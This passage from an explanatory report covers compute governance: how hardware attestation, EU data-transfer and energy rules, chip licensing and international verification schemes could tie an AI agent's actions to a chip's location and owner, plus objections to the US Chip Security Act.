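The hospital has the opposite concern. It wants to know about one request for one file, and it doesn't much mind who owns the server as long as the owner can't read the records. A rule that limited what an agent may do according to who controls it would have to join the two. Suppose a law barred agents acting for certain foreign companies from reading European patient records. An official would need evidence for five links:

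1. A signed report contains the hash of the request, which ties the request to a machine.
2. The certificate for the report's key identifies the machine's processor.
3. A register or an ownership endorsement gives the processor's owner.
4. A rental record shows which customer was using the machine at that minute.
5. The agent's permission names the person or company it was acting for.

Export controls focus on the third and fourth links, and the hospital's rule uses the first, second and fifth. The fourth is the hardest to check from outside, because normally only the cloud company knows which customer had which machine. If the cloud company uses AMD's alternative signing key, which doesn't identify the chip, the second link fails unless the company agrees to reveal which chip it was.

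The remote-access threshold doesn't translate into a rule for actions either. TPP measures how fast a customer's chips could run, not how much work they do. The fact that an agent read one file on one B200 doesn't show whether the same customer has 333 others.

### Where EU law lets data go

The hospital requires a machine inside the EU, which is stricter than EU law. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets personal data leave the EU if the European Commission has decided that the destination protects it well enough (an "adequacy decision"), or if the parties use other safeguards such as standard contractual clauses. Switzerland and the United Kingdom have adequacy decisions.

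This changes the Dublin case, where the hospital refused a server that could have been in Northern Ireland. All the land within range was in Ireland or the United Kingdom, so the GDPR's rule on transfers would not have barred the hospital from using the server. Sofia is different, because nearby Serbia has no adequacy decision. A hospital that wants only to comply with the GDPR could therefore accept slower replies in Dublin than in Sofia.

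Who can access the data also matters legally. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, treats remote access from another country as a possible transfer. An administrator in Virginia who can open files on a Frankfurt server may therefore create a transfer, even if the chip stays in Frankfurt and passes every timing check.

Under the GDPR, companies prove compliance mostly with documents. A company that processes data for a hospital must do so under a contract, supply the information needed to show that it complies, and allow audits. Rules for particular sectors are more specific. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, a bank's contract with a technology supplier must name the regions or countries where the supplier will process and store data, and the supplier must give notice before changing them. Germany lets health providers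 use cloud services only in permitted countries and only if the service has a report under C5, a security catalogue from Germany's federal cybersecurity agency.

C5 reports are often called attestations in English, but an accountant, rather than a chip, signs them. The usual kind covers how a service worked over a past period of months. It can cover backups, staff access and other matters that no processor can measure. Unlike a landmark, it can't show where one server was at 14:32. Neither kind of evidence replaces the other, and none of these laws requires the hospital to collect evidence from a landmark.

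The hospital can still ask for it by contract. The contract might require the operator to supply a fresh quote and a timed reply with every request, and let the hospital refuse payment for requests without them. Public buyers have a little less freedom, because EU procurement law generally stops them from specifying one company's product without adding "or equivalent". A public hospital should therefore describe the evidence it needs, such as a report signed by a key that the operator can't read, rather than name Intel TDX. In October 2025, the European Commission published a framework for its own cloud purchases that scores bidders on matters such as which country's law applies to them and who controls their supply chain. Hardware evidence could support some of the bidders' answers, but a chip's signature can't show which court has jurisdiction over the chip's owner.

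### What energy law asks for

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation that includes the model's energy consumption, which they can estimate from the computing resources used if they don't know it. The AI Office and national authorities can ask for the documentation, but developers don't have to publish it. Developers of free, open-source models are exempt unless the model poses what the Act calls a systemic risk, so a hospital may be using an open model for which nobody had to produce a figure.

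The code of practice that accompanies the Act includes a form for this documentation, with a field for the energy used in training, in megawatt-hours. For inference, the form covers only the amount of computation in a benchmark, because inference energy also depends on factors outside the model.

The duty doesn't extend to an agent's actions because the developer knows its model but not the operator's server, how many customers share it, or which tools the agent will run. Energy per token varies so much between tasks that no single figure for a model could cover them all.

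A second EU law, the Energy Efficiency Directive, requires data centres with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment to report their electricity use, renewable energy and other figures once a year. These reports give a regulator a good deal of information about the whole site but almost none about a single task. If the smallest such site ran at full power all year, its computers would use 4.38 gigawatt-hours, as much as 146 million tasks of 30 Wh each.

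A rule for single actions would have to apply to operators, because they hold the readings. It would also need a standard way to divide a server's energy use among customers. Until such a rule exists, the hospital has to rely on its contract and on what the operator is willing to show when it acts on its preference for low-carbon power.

### Licences that run out

Export controls apply when a chip is sold or moved. Some researchers would have the chip itself go on checking that its use is permitted. In *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024), Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues at RAND describe offline licensing, in which a chip works only while it holds a valid licence for a limited amount of processing. In simplified form, a regulator would issue

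licence = Sign(regulator's key, chip identifier ‖ licence number ‖ allowance)

The chip checks the signature, adds the allowance to an internal counter and subtracts from the counter as it runs. An allowance of 720 hours would last for 30 days of continuous use. The licence number stops the owner from loading the same licence twice. The counter has to keep its value through a power cut, or the owner could restore the full allowance by unplugging the machine.

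Such a licence can only limit what the chip or its measured software can count. Hardware can count clock cycles, operations and bytes, and measured software can count output tokens or calls to a tool, but neither can count "research with dangerous applications". A regulator that wants to limit such research has to use a countable proxy, such as the size of a training run, and will then catch some harmless projects and miss some harmful ones.

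An allowance also has to apply to the total use across all machines. If a permit gives an agent 100 hours of GPU time and the operator copies the agent to eight GPUs, each with its own counter, the copies can use 800 hours in total. The regulator would have to divide the allowance before issuing it or keep one shared counter.

For an ordinary service, the relying party can often count an agent's actions itself. If the hospital allows an agent ten files a day, its record server can count them without special hardware. A counter in the chip is worth adding only for things the relying party never sees, such as how much computation went into training a model.

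The two kinds of limit also differ in how much stops when a renewal fails. An agent loses access to patient records if the hospital's server stops renewing its permission, whereas everything running on a machine stops if a regulator doesn't renew the chip's licence. A fault or cyberattack at the licensing office could halt thousands of machines on the same day.

### Checking an international agreement

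Suppose several governments agreed not to train models above a certain size without telling one another. Each would want proof that the others were complying, and none would want to reveal its models or data. Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to do this in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023):

1. Firmware on each chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights in its memory, in a form that an inspector can retrieve later.
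2. The owner keeps a record of each training run that is detailed enough to explain the snapshots.
3. Inspectors examine a sample of chips and check the snapshots against the owner's records.
4. Governments track the supply of chips, so that nobody can build up a large secret stock.

Sampling makes the third step practical. If 1% of a country's registered chips took part in a forbidden run, inspectors who examined 300 at random would find at least one of them about 95% of the time (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). If the run used only unregistered chips, inspectors would find none of those chips, however many registered ones they examined. The agreement would therefore depend more on a complete count of chips than on the signatures.

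Attestation could reduce the work in steps 2 and 3, because a signed record of a training run, like those that PAL\*M produces, would save inspectors from repeating the run. But a state that controls the building might extract a key and sign a false record. Also, most of the relevant chips come from American companies, and China would have little reason to accept evidence that depends on a key held by NVIDIA. The United States would have the same difficulty with chips from Huawei.

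*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes combining the chips' security features with separate monitoring devices attached to them and with evidence from people, including whistleblowers. The parties could inspect a monitoring device together before installing it, which is much easier than agreeing on what is inside a modern GPU. A cheating state would then have to defeat several checks that have little in common. Governments have not yet adopted such a system, and the designs need more research.

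### Objections and replies

The Semiconductor Industry Association, a trade group to which NVIDIA belongs, opposed the Chip Security Act in March 2026. It called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who co-sponsors the bill, said in November that NVIDIA's representatives had told him privately that the company could do the tracking. Newsroom America, citing MIT Technology Review, reports that NVIDIA put nothing in writing and didn't respond to requests for comment.

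Foster's account is one side of a private conversation, but other evidence supports it. A rudimentary timing check already exists for the H100, and within three weeks of Foster's interview NVIDIA announced that it would require a location tool, though it gave no start date. The association's objection is weaker than it sounds against the March text, which asks only for techniques that are "feasible and appropriate". The objection is stronger against the expectation that the checks will stop a well-equipped smuggler who can extract keys.

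China's objection is about control. In July 2025 its internet regulator summoned NVIDIA over alleged "backdoor" risks in the H20, a chip designed for the Chinese market, and cited American calls for tracking. NVIDIA denied that its chips have backdoors. Supporters of the Chip Security Act can reply that it bans kill switches, which let someone disable a chip remotely. A location check doesn't need a kill switch, since the chip only has to sign a nonce and return it.

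The ban wouldn't fully reassure a suspicious buyer, because it only limits what the US government can demand under this law. The manufacturer still signs the firmware, and a later update could add functions that the buyer can't inspect. Buyers can read the public source code of Fleet Intelligence's monitoring program, but that doesn't show them what the chip's firmware does. The ban may also conflict with renewable licences, since a chip that stops when nobody renews its licence gives the licensing office much the same power as a kill switch. Congress would probably have to choose between the ban and renewable licences for exported chips.

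Privacy concerns cloud companies as well as their customers. A foreign company that runs Fleet Intelligence sends figures such as power use to an American supplier, and these could show how busy its machines are. The remote-access rule also pushes the company to collect more information about its customers. A system designed only to catch smuggling could collect much less. The landmark could report whether the chip was inside the permitted area and delete the times, and an independent operator could withhold the results from the chip seller. Auditors investigating a case would still need the details, so the operator would have to keep some records for a limited time.

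The rule also burdens customers who have done nothing wrong. The executive whom Martin interviewed said that buyers in Malaysia who had already passed background checks now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance", and he worried about treating a whole region as suspect. Good location evidence might eventually give these buyers a quick way to show that their chips haven't moved, but so far the rule doesn't offer them an easier licence for providing it.

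Almost any of these rules would strengthen NVIDIA's position, because it makes the chips, certifies their keys, runs the service that checks them and plans to make some customers install its software. CSET's independent landmarks would remove one of those roles. Regulators could also require manufacturers to publish their certificates and reference values so that other companies could run verifiers. Even then, the keys inside the chips would still come from NVIDIA.

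Strict rules could also exclude older equipment. Fleet Intelligence can't attest an H100 or H200, and a V100 has no confidential mode. The Chip Security Act could accommodate such chips because the Commerce Department could accept inspections instead. The Act's March text also applies only when somebody exports, re-exports or transfers a chip, so it doesn't seem to cover a chip already installed abroad until that chip moves or changes hands.

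On hardware with an open design, an owner who can replace the firmware can make it report anything, unless a fixed part of the chip measures the replacement first. With such a part, the owner could run any firmware and the verifier would see its hash. A rule that accepted only firmware signed by the manufacturer would ban this kind of machine. To allow it, a rule could accept any firmware with a known and reviewed hash.
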